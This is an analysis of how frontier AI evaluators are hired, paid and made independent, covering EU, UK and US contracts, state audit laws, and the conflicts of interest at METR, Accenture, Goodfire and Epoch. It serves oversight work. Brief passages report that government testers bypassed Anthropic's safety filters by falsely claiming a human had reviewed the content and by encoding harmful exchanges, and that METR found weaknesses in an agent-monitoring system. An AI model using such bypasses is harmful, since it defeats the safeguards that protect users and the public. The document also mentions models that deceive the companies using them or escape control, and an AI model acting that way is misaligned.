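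Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for these rules. Experts it appoints can therefore rely on a legal power to get access, while METR and Apollo Research have to negotiate for it.

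For each of the five risks, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. They fit existing public tests into that framework, build new tests, and write a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments. The AI Office can also order red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people perform a dangerous task. The contractors brief the office regularly on new models and incidents. The Lot 6 contractor supplies software, cloud infrastructure and a method for testing agents on long, interactive tasks.

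The Commission will keep the new tests private. This stops developers from tuning their models to the questions, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking whether a test measures what it should. Publication of the results is likely to be limited too, because the Commission normally owns the results of its service contracts and the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying it to protect trade secrets. A contractor who finds a serious problem will report it to the AI Office and may never be free to publish it. The public then depends on the AI Office to act, though the office has powers that no private evaluator has. A scientific panel of 60 experts also advises the office, according to CAIS (2026), a nonprofit with a researcher on the panel.

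Lot 5 went to a team led by the consultancy Technopolis Group, whose collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work runs until the end of 2028 and includes a "technical compliance toolkit". Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so it knows the rules well but also has some stake in their being seen to work.

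### The CBRN consortium

Lot 1 went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, the nonprofit that specialises in attacking safeguards. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI governance and risk modelling (FAR.AI, 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise, and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. FAR.AI is also a red-teaming subcontractor on Lot 4.

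SecureBio (2026) says that, for its share of the work, it will fit established biology tests, such as its own Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and write new ones for threats that existing tests miss. It will also have human experts take the tests, because a model's score means little without a trained virologist's score for comparison. It will build infrastructure to run the tests the same way on every model.

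The budget is small for a programme of this breadth. If the Commission spends the full €1.8 million over three years, the six organisations will share €600,000 a year, or €100,000 each on average. That would pay for a few specialists, so the consortium will probably have to rely heavily on its members' existing tests and staff.

At least two members also work with developers. SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model and is reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, FAR.AI tested the company's safeguards by attacking them before the model's release in 2025. In its announcement of the EU award, FAR.AI calls itself an independent nonprofit and does not mention this work.

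The overlap helps the AI Office because people who have already tried to break a developer's safeguards know where to look for weaknesses. But SecureBio is now helping a regulator judge models from OpenAI and Anthropic while it needs access from both companies for its other projects. A member could also assess a model for the Commission after testing it for the developer. The Commission could reduce that problem by assigning the model to another member, but only one of the lead partners specializes in biology, so it would have little choice for biology evaluations.

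### British contracts

UK AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs its own tests and buys additional work through the department. Three contracts show how much that additional work can vary.

In October 2024 the institute wanted many more evaluations of dangerous capabilities than its own staff could write, so it set up a fund to buy them. It hired the firm Smarter Society to administer the fund until March 2025, under a contract that DSIT (2025) valued at £2.3 million. The fund used public money to meet one buyer's needs, unlike the pooled funding that some people propose for evaluations of many developers.

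Rethink Priorities UK won a larger contract in July 2025. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the contract covers research and evaluations of what models can do in cyberattacks and when acting on their own. The department received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms, and weighted quality at 70% and price at 20%. The final value was £5 million, twice the initial estimate.

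SaferAI, the partner in the EU consortium, received a much smaller contract, worth £63,542.92, on 2 October 2025. The contract was to review the risk assessment methods of UK AISI, the government's own evaluator. The buyer was the purchasing team that DSIT shares with Britain's energy department. DSIT (2025) awarded the contract without a call for competition and received one bid. It cited an absence of competition "for technical reasons" but did not explain further. The single bid could mean that few organisations can do such work, but for so small a contract the department may have approached only the supplier it wanted.

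In all three cases the government is the client and receives the work. The award notices do not cover publication rights, which depend on the contracts.

UK AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers for access to unreleased models, because its funding comes with no legal power to demand access. The same is true of CAISI, its American counterpart. Voluntary access can still be extensive. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its safety filters, unprotected models, safeguard design documents, and the filters' live scores for each input. During critical phases, the two sides were in daily contact. The testers found they could get past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content. They also developed an attack that evaded detection by encoding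 harmful exchanges, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards rather than patching only that flaw.

Anthropic chose which of these findings to describe, so readers can learn more from its account about the value of cooperation than about the remaining weaknesses. The account still shows that voluntary access can be enough to find serious flaws when a developer wants to cooperate, though the EU's legal powers matter more when a developer is unwilling.

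### American contracts and agreements

SecureBio had won an award from CAISI before the EU contract, and it counts the two as its major government contracts for biological evaluations. In both cases, a public body pays a specialist to develop tests that help it judge models.

Scale AI is a private company that supplies AI developers with training data and also runs a research lab for evaluations. In 2025 it announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to develop tests together in areas that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad.

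The government helps write the test, but the developer decides whether to run it and who sees the result. Scale argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing infrastructure, which it thought was unlikely to keep up with demand. Scale may be right, but a developer can keep a poor result private, so the scores the institute sees would be skewed toward good ones. The EU's arrangement avoids this problem because the AI Office decides which models to examine.

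### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it leaves open whether an outsider takes part. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, includes a duty on external evaluation in its chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while others have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

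Under that chapter, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience evaluating models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The developer must give them enough access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test inputs or the model's answers without their permission, which makes it harder for the developer to learn what the test contains.

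There are two exemptions:

- The developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risk is already known to be acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known features that would raise the risk.
- The developer can go ahead without an outside evaluator if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The developer must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

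The similarity exemption is sensible for minor updates, and a frontier model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors should not qualify. But the developer makes the comparison, at least initially, using the kind of internal tests that outside evaluation is supposed to check.

The exemption for developers that fail to find an evaluator could matter more. A search might fail because nobody available knows enough about, say, radiological weapons, or because the developer offered terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The Code does not set a fee or guarantee publication rights, so the AI Office would have to examine the offer to determine why the search failed.

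Under the Code, the developer hires the evaluator, and the AI Office is the main official reader. Developers send the Office a model report that includes any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements. A developer that used no outside evaluator must explain which exemption applied. The Code leaves evaluators in control of publishing their findings but does not override their contracts, so an evaluator that has accepted a clause requiring approval before publication is still bound by it.

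Critics suspected that developers had shaped the Code in their own favour. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting while civil society groups faced restrictions. The Commission replied that all participants had equal opportunities to engage. Neither the finding nor the reply establishes whether lobbying led to the exemptions, which also have a practical justification because evaluators are scarce.

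### Illinois, New York and California

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but only Illinois requires an outside audit.

| Law | In force | Duty concerning outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Obtain an annual independent audit, from 1 January 2028 |

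Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act as the first American law to require third-party audits of frontier AI developers. The act passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later modifications, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audit requirement applies only to "large" frontier developers, which the state laws define as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

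Under Illinois's AI safety law, the developer hires and pays an auditor to examine its compliance and internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and its payment may not depend on the result (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It also has a right to the materials it needs (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The Act also regulates how the results are reported, kept and published, and exempts some information from freedom-of-information requests.

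Which firms are excluded will depend largely on how the state interprets "financial interest". A narrow reading might exclude only firms that own shares in the developer, while a broader one could also exclude those that have other business with it, such as Accenture in Anthropic's case.

A more basic limit is that the audit mainly tests whether a company follows a safety framework it wrote itself. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but a developer can still set itself undemanding rules and pass. The audit would reveal that a company had skipped a promised test, but it would not necessarily find a dangerous capability that the company had never promised to look for.

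The late start gives developers time to prepare, as Skadden notes. Auditors may need that time more, because few organisations in 2026 had both the technical skill and the audit experience. But the delay also means developers will release many models before the first mandatory audit.

New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, would also have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but an amendment removed this requirement before the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Older summaries can mislead on this point. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still lists an annual audit with a published report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes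 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under the Act. MultiState quotes a provision that lets the department consider further "reporting or publication requirements". The department could presumably use it to demand more detail about outside evaluations, but requiring such evaluations would stretch that wording.

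California's SB 53 does not require independent audits, and New York did not require them either as of July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, both states instead require large developers to disclose how much they involved third-party evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The rule still has some value because customers, journalists and investors can compare companies, and a developer may not want to be the only one with nothing to report. But a company can describe a four-day test as third-party involvement, so the comparison is useful only if companies also disclose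 how much time and access the evaluators had.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require independent audits nationwide. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements increase with the size of the developer and that its sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Depending on the final wording, such a law could displace the Illinois audits before they begin. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

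Under the bill, the government would license competing private verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work failed in practice. Verifiers would judge whether a developer had adequately mitigated catastrophic risk, a more demanding question than whether it had followed its own rules. Fathom (2026), which has long promoted this model, argues that any testing method written into law would soon be out of date, while competing verifiers could keep improving theirs.

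The weak point of this competition is that it depends on feedback that may come too late. Financial auditors' errors often come to light within a few years, when a company restates its accounts or collapses. A verifier that wrongly approves a dangerous model may look competent until a catastrophe happens, and revoking its licence afterwards would help little. Fathom recognises part of this problem and wants the government to have more tools to make companies close safety gaps early, not "only once a catastrophe is imminent".

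OpenAI supports mandatory audits in principle but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer that already works with outside evaluators would lose little if its competitors had to do the same, but it would care a great deal about the standard and who grants the licences.

### The White House Accord

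The accord of 29 September 2026 addresses some of the same issues but is not legally binding. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

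The outside assessor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. As in a compliance audit, controls could pass because they work as designed, even if they are too weak for the danger.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties, names no auditors and puts no federal agency in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it prescribes no common testing method. The companies are to develop standards among themselves at regular meetings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". That remark fits how the companies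 will develop the standards, but it poorly describes the outside auditor's role.

National Law Review still considers the accord significant because the largest developers endorsed the principle that management should not be the only judge of its own controls. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law as the technology develops, which could make it harder for them to oppose mandatory audits outright.

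For now, a signatory could satisfy the accord by hiring an evaluator on narrow terms and showing the report only to its board. From 2028, a large developer covered by the Illinois law will need an auditor who meets the state's independence test and has a legal right to see the relevant materials.

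## What conflicts of interest do evaluators have?

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. The tie is enough to establish a conflict, but proving bias requires further evidence, such as a draft that the evaluator softened, a result that another team could not reproduce, or a pattern of more favourable findings about companies with closer ties. From 2028, Illinois will exclude auditors with a financial interest in the developer they audit, but many ties between evaluators and developers involve neither shares nor fees.

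An evaluation can be biased without containing anything false, because evaluators decide which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out hidden abilities, and how to word doubtful conclusions. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending only on how it counted cheating. An evaluator who wants to please a developer, perhaps without realising it, can make all these choices in the developer's favour.

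### How each tie could bend a finding

An evaluator paid by a developer may lose that income if it reports unfavourable results. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor giving an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" The pressure is greater when one client supplies most of the evaluator's income, and there are only a few other frontier developers that could replace that client. Andrew Freedman of Fathom expects evaluators that depend on developers for revenue to "start rubber-stamping stuff", although he has an interest in saying so, since Fathom promotes government licensing as the alternative.

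Some evaluators refuse payment from the companies they evaluate. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing standards, took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind and has a policy of refusing cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These evaluators need donors, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to sustain the field.

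An evaluator's other business with the developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. A consultancy that sells services built on a developer's model could lose both the developer's goodwill and its own customers if it reports a serious flaw. An evaluator that owns shares in the developer has a similar conflict, because a damaging report lowers their value. A young evaluation company may also hope that the developer will hire it again or buy it. That hope does not appear in its accounts, so outsiders usually learn of it only when someone reports on talks between the two companies.

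Evaluators recruit from developers because few other places teach people how frontier models are built. METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, and its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. A former employee may still have friends at the developer, and perhaps shares in it, or may have left angry and judge it too harshly. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer will not want to offend it. Marriages and friendships between evaluators and developers' staff create similar conflicts, even when nobody changes jobs.

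A donor that supports an evaluator may also own part of a developer. This can influence the evaluator even if the donor gives no instructions. A foundation with a large shareholding has more to give away when the share price rises, and an evaluator that knows this may hesitate to report findings that could lower the price and reduce its next grant. The influence is weaker than that of a fee from the developer, because the donor may care far more about safety than about the price of its shares, and an evaluator with many donors can manage without any one of them.

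Even an evaluator with no financial ties needs access to the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier research that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. These risks have led to calls for a safe harbour, a rule that protects researchers who test models in good faith.

### The researchers' letter and AEF-1

The open letter that Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers signed appeared on 18 September 2026 and asks that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes three minimum conditions:

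- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Under the letter's three conditions, a developer may pay an evaluator a fixed fee as long as the amount does not depend on what the evaluator reports. The conditions do not cover shared donors, former colleagues or free use of models. They also do not specify how much business is "significant" or whether a small shareholding counts as ownership.

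The voluntary standard AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations (Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*). It sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Conrad Stosz of Transluce chairs the Forum, and METR helped write the standard, according to METR's *Careers* page. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules for their own independence. This is common in young professions, and evaluators know better than most people where the pressure on them comes from. But even when an evaluation followed AEF-1, readers still need to know which ties the evaluator had and who, if anyone, checked.

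### Accenture

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, on the day the researchers published their letter. Anthropic funds the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

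The fee is probably a smaller problem than the joint business. If Anthropic paid its whole $1 billion to Accenture in equal instalments, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of nearly $70 billion. A firm of that size could lose the contract with little effect, though the loss might matter a great deal to Faculty. But if Faculty found that Claude models sometimes deceive the companies that use them, Accenture's consultants would have to explain this to clients they had persuaded to adopt Claude.

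The same relationship arguably gives Accenture a reason to look hard for flaws, because it will have to deal with the consequences if a product it recommended fails. This argument is fair for faults that customers would notice, but less convincing for rare and severe risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, because most of the harm would fall on people who are not Accenture's clients.

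Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem in its announcement, saying that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources but that it was paying Accenture itself because the work was urgent. Pooled funding would address the conflict created by the fee but leave the joint business group in place. Tom's Guide compared that group with the letter's second condition, which the arrangement fails on any ordinary reading of "significant". The criticism concerns the relationship and does not identify any Faculty finding shown to be slanted.

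### METR

METR does not accept money from developers, so it is funded mainly by donations. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, which supported METR and the research institute RAND together (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)). Later donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the EU AI Office.

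METR's income has grown quickly. Its *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, while CNBC puts the contributions it received in all of 2024 at $13.6 million. Doubling the newer figure to get an annual rate of $142 million, as some critics have done, assumes METR will raise as much again in the next six months. Donors also often pay out commitments over several years.

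METR has also tightened its rules on donations. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes once listed among METR's conflicting incentives that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

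David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Sacks is a technology investor who had previously attacked Anthropic's politics, but his motives don't determine whether the ties exist. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This addresses the most direct kind of influence, but not the question about investors and former colleagues.

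The most widely spread version of the charge came from Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, whose post on X drew nearly 5 million views. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. Bass claims that Moskovitz's stake helps to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without checking it. It cites Forbes for the size of the stake, which was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion at the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026 funding round.

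Several links in Bass's chain are uncertain. Moskovitz says his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the shares did not go to his organisation. Good Ventures' latest tax filing does not name Anthropic, but it groups private investments together. METR's donor list includes neither organisation, but it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds without identifying their original donors.

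Sacks is right in the simpler sense that METR has donors with ties to Anthropic's investors. The same list includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. Under the policy on its donation page, METR would decline a small gift from a junior Anthropic employee, but the page does not mention people who hold large stakes in Anthropic without working there.

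The available evidence gives little support for the idea that these ties lead METR to favour the companies it evaluates. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and reported finding several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a similar result. METR's November study of research speed at Anthropic was also awkward for the company, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

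METR's record does not allow a statistical comparison of its evaluations with and without developer involvement. Of the 15 model evaluations listed on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR did 12 in partnership with a developer and three without any company involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. If METR's reports on those three were harsher or milder than the others, a reader could not tell whether the difference came from the lack of a partnership or from the models themselves.

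Better evidence of influence comes from METR itself and concerns access. In a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected both the design of the exercise and individual decisions. Any of the four developers could withdraw without the public learning of it. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

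Leaving out a claim that one cannot defend is good practice, but the other concessions disadvantage readers more. A company that expected a bad result could have left quietly. All four stayed to the end, which is mildly reassuring about this report but does not guarantee that companies would stay for the next one. Without comparisons, readers also lose an obvious way to check whether METR showed favouritism by describing the same weakness more gently at one company than at another. METR stands by its conclusions and, to its credit, has been open about these pressures in a way that most evaluators have not.

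METR also receives what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which developers charge for using their models), which it uses for engineering and general research as well as for evaluations. When a model is already on sale, free use of it is a gift with a market price. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could presumably start paying for some of this use, or at least publish what it is worth. Access to an unreleased model has no market price because no one can buy it.

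### Goodfire

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, has investors who expect a return. According to thezvi's summary of a report in The Information, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire rejected the idea because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

The refusal suggests that Goodfire's managers were not desperate to sell. But the bid was four times the $1.25 billion at which investors had valued the company in February, and the managers are unlikely to forget it. A later offer may depend partly on how useful and agreeable OpenAI finds Goodfire's researchers. This incentive would be troubling if the public relied on Goodfire to judge OpenAI's safety claims, but it matters less while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

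Goodfire also has financial ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Anthropic took part in the $50 million funding round that Goodfire announced in April 2025, and Menlo Ventures, which led the round, is also a major investor in Anthropic. Goodfire might therefore praise OpenAI to encourage a takeover or criticise it to please a shareholder, and there is no reason to expect these incentives to cancel out. A sceptical reader could dismiss its findings about OpenAI whether they were favourable or not.

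The stake also raises a confidentiality concern, because OpenAI will want to be sure that nothing Goodfire learns about OpenAI's models reaches Anthropic. There is no public sign that Goodfire has leaked anything or biased a result in either direction.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch did not say at the time that OpenAI had paid for them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. That day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was funding the benchmark.

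Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. He conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

Here the evaluator's client was also the company taking the test, and it held most of the answers. Even so, nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This was far below OpenAI's figure, but Epoch noted that OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different set of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. The gap does not prove that either score was dishonest. Epoch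 published its result even though it was embarrassing for its funder, which is evidence against the idea that the money had bought its silence.

Epoch has since publicly explained which problems OpenAI owns and can see. For Tier 4, a harder set from July 2025, it disclosed OpenAI's funding and withheld 20 of the 50 problems from the company. Readers can therefore compare an OpenAI model's scores on problems the company has and hasn't seen, which disclosure alone would not allow. A much higher score on the problems OpenAI has seen would be a specific reason for suspicion, while equal scores would make the funding less of a concern.

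Earlier disclosure would still have helped a lot. The mathematicians could have decided whether to write problems for OpenAI, and readers in December could have been more cautious about the 25% score. The case also shows that a confidentiality clause can cause a scandal over an ordinary commercial relationship.

### Which ties call for a ban

Disclosure works when readers can act on it, for example by looking for a second opinion or checking the result on problems the developer has not seen. But readers cannot calculate how much a $200 million contract influenced a conclusion, and someone who has to decide about a model next week may have no second opinion available. Separating staff helps when the conflict belongs to one person or team, but does little when the managers above both teams profit from a good result. A ban removes the tie but also excludes people or money that a small field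 may need.

| Tie | Suitable remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that depends on the findings | Ban | The work does not require it |
| Fixed fee | Disclosure of the amount and its share of the evaluator's income | Evaluators need income, and the share indicates how much they could afford to lose |
| Other significant business with the developer | Ban | Separate teams still answer to the same management |
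| Shares in the developer | Ban for the organisation and for staff on the project | Owners can sell them |
| Hope of a takeover | Ban on talks during the work and for a period afterwards | Readers cannot see a hope |
| Earlier or later employment | Cooling-off period, then disclosure | The field needs people who know how developers work |
| Family and close friends | Separation of staff | A colleague can take over |
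| Shared donors | Disclosure of the original donors and a cap on each one's share | Few large donors have no ties to AI |
| Free access and goodwill | Guaranteed access | Neither disclosure nor separation removes the dependence, and a ban would end the work |

Whether to use fixed fees is a judgement that depends largely on who chooses the evaluator and on what experiments with auditors' pay have found. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of evaluators' financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and evaluators in either direction. Cooling-off periods have a real drawback in a field with a few dozen organisations. An engineer who left OpenAI and had to wait two years would return with badly outdated knowledge. It would probably be more sensible to bar that engineer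 only from assessing OpenAI for a time, although they might then be judging their old employer's rivals.

Banning donors who hold shares in AI companies might do more harm than good, though it would satisfy METR's critics. Several early donors to AI safety also invested early in Anthropic, often for related reasons. Refusing all their money would push evaluators to rely more on developers' fees, which create a more direct conflict. A cap is more practical. If no donor with a stake in a developer supplied more than, say, 10% of METR's income, METR could publish a damaging report and survive losing any one of them. To apply this cap, METR would first need to know who contributes to the pooled funds on its list.

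Dependence on access is the hardest conflict of interest to remove, and it affects every evaluator that tests unreleased models, including those that take no money. In an exemplary footnote, METR disclosed that its relationship with developers influenced the *Frontier Risk Report*, but readers still don't get the comparisons METR chose not to draw. Evaluators stop fearing the loss of access only when developers cannot deny it, as with the experts the European Commission can appoint under the AI Act.

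The EU may also become the first authority to specify which ties should disqualify an evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on the independence and qualifications that the AI Office should expect of outside evaluators under the Code of Practice. A strict rule against other business with developers would exclude a firm in Accenture's position. If the rule also covered free access to models, it would exclude nearly everyone with experience testing them.

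## Does it matter who pays and chooses the evaluator?

Rules against particular ties between a company and its evaluator can still let the company choose and pay that evaluator. Economists have studied what happens when someone else does both, although in pollution control and local government rather than AI.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best experiment on this question, run over two years with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the regulator.

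This system's written rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

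The sample consisted of all 473 factories in two industrial regions that fell under the audit rule. A lottery placed 233 of them in a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
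- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

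The regulator learned very little from the audits under the old system. For particulate matter from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but repeat measurements found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of factories as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

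The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of factories as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings. Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where a reading exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

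Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully about factories in the new system than about those in the old one, so the improvement cannot have come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

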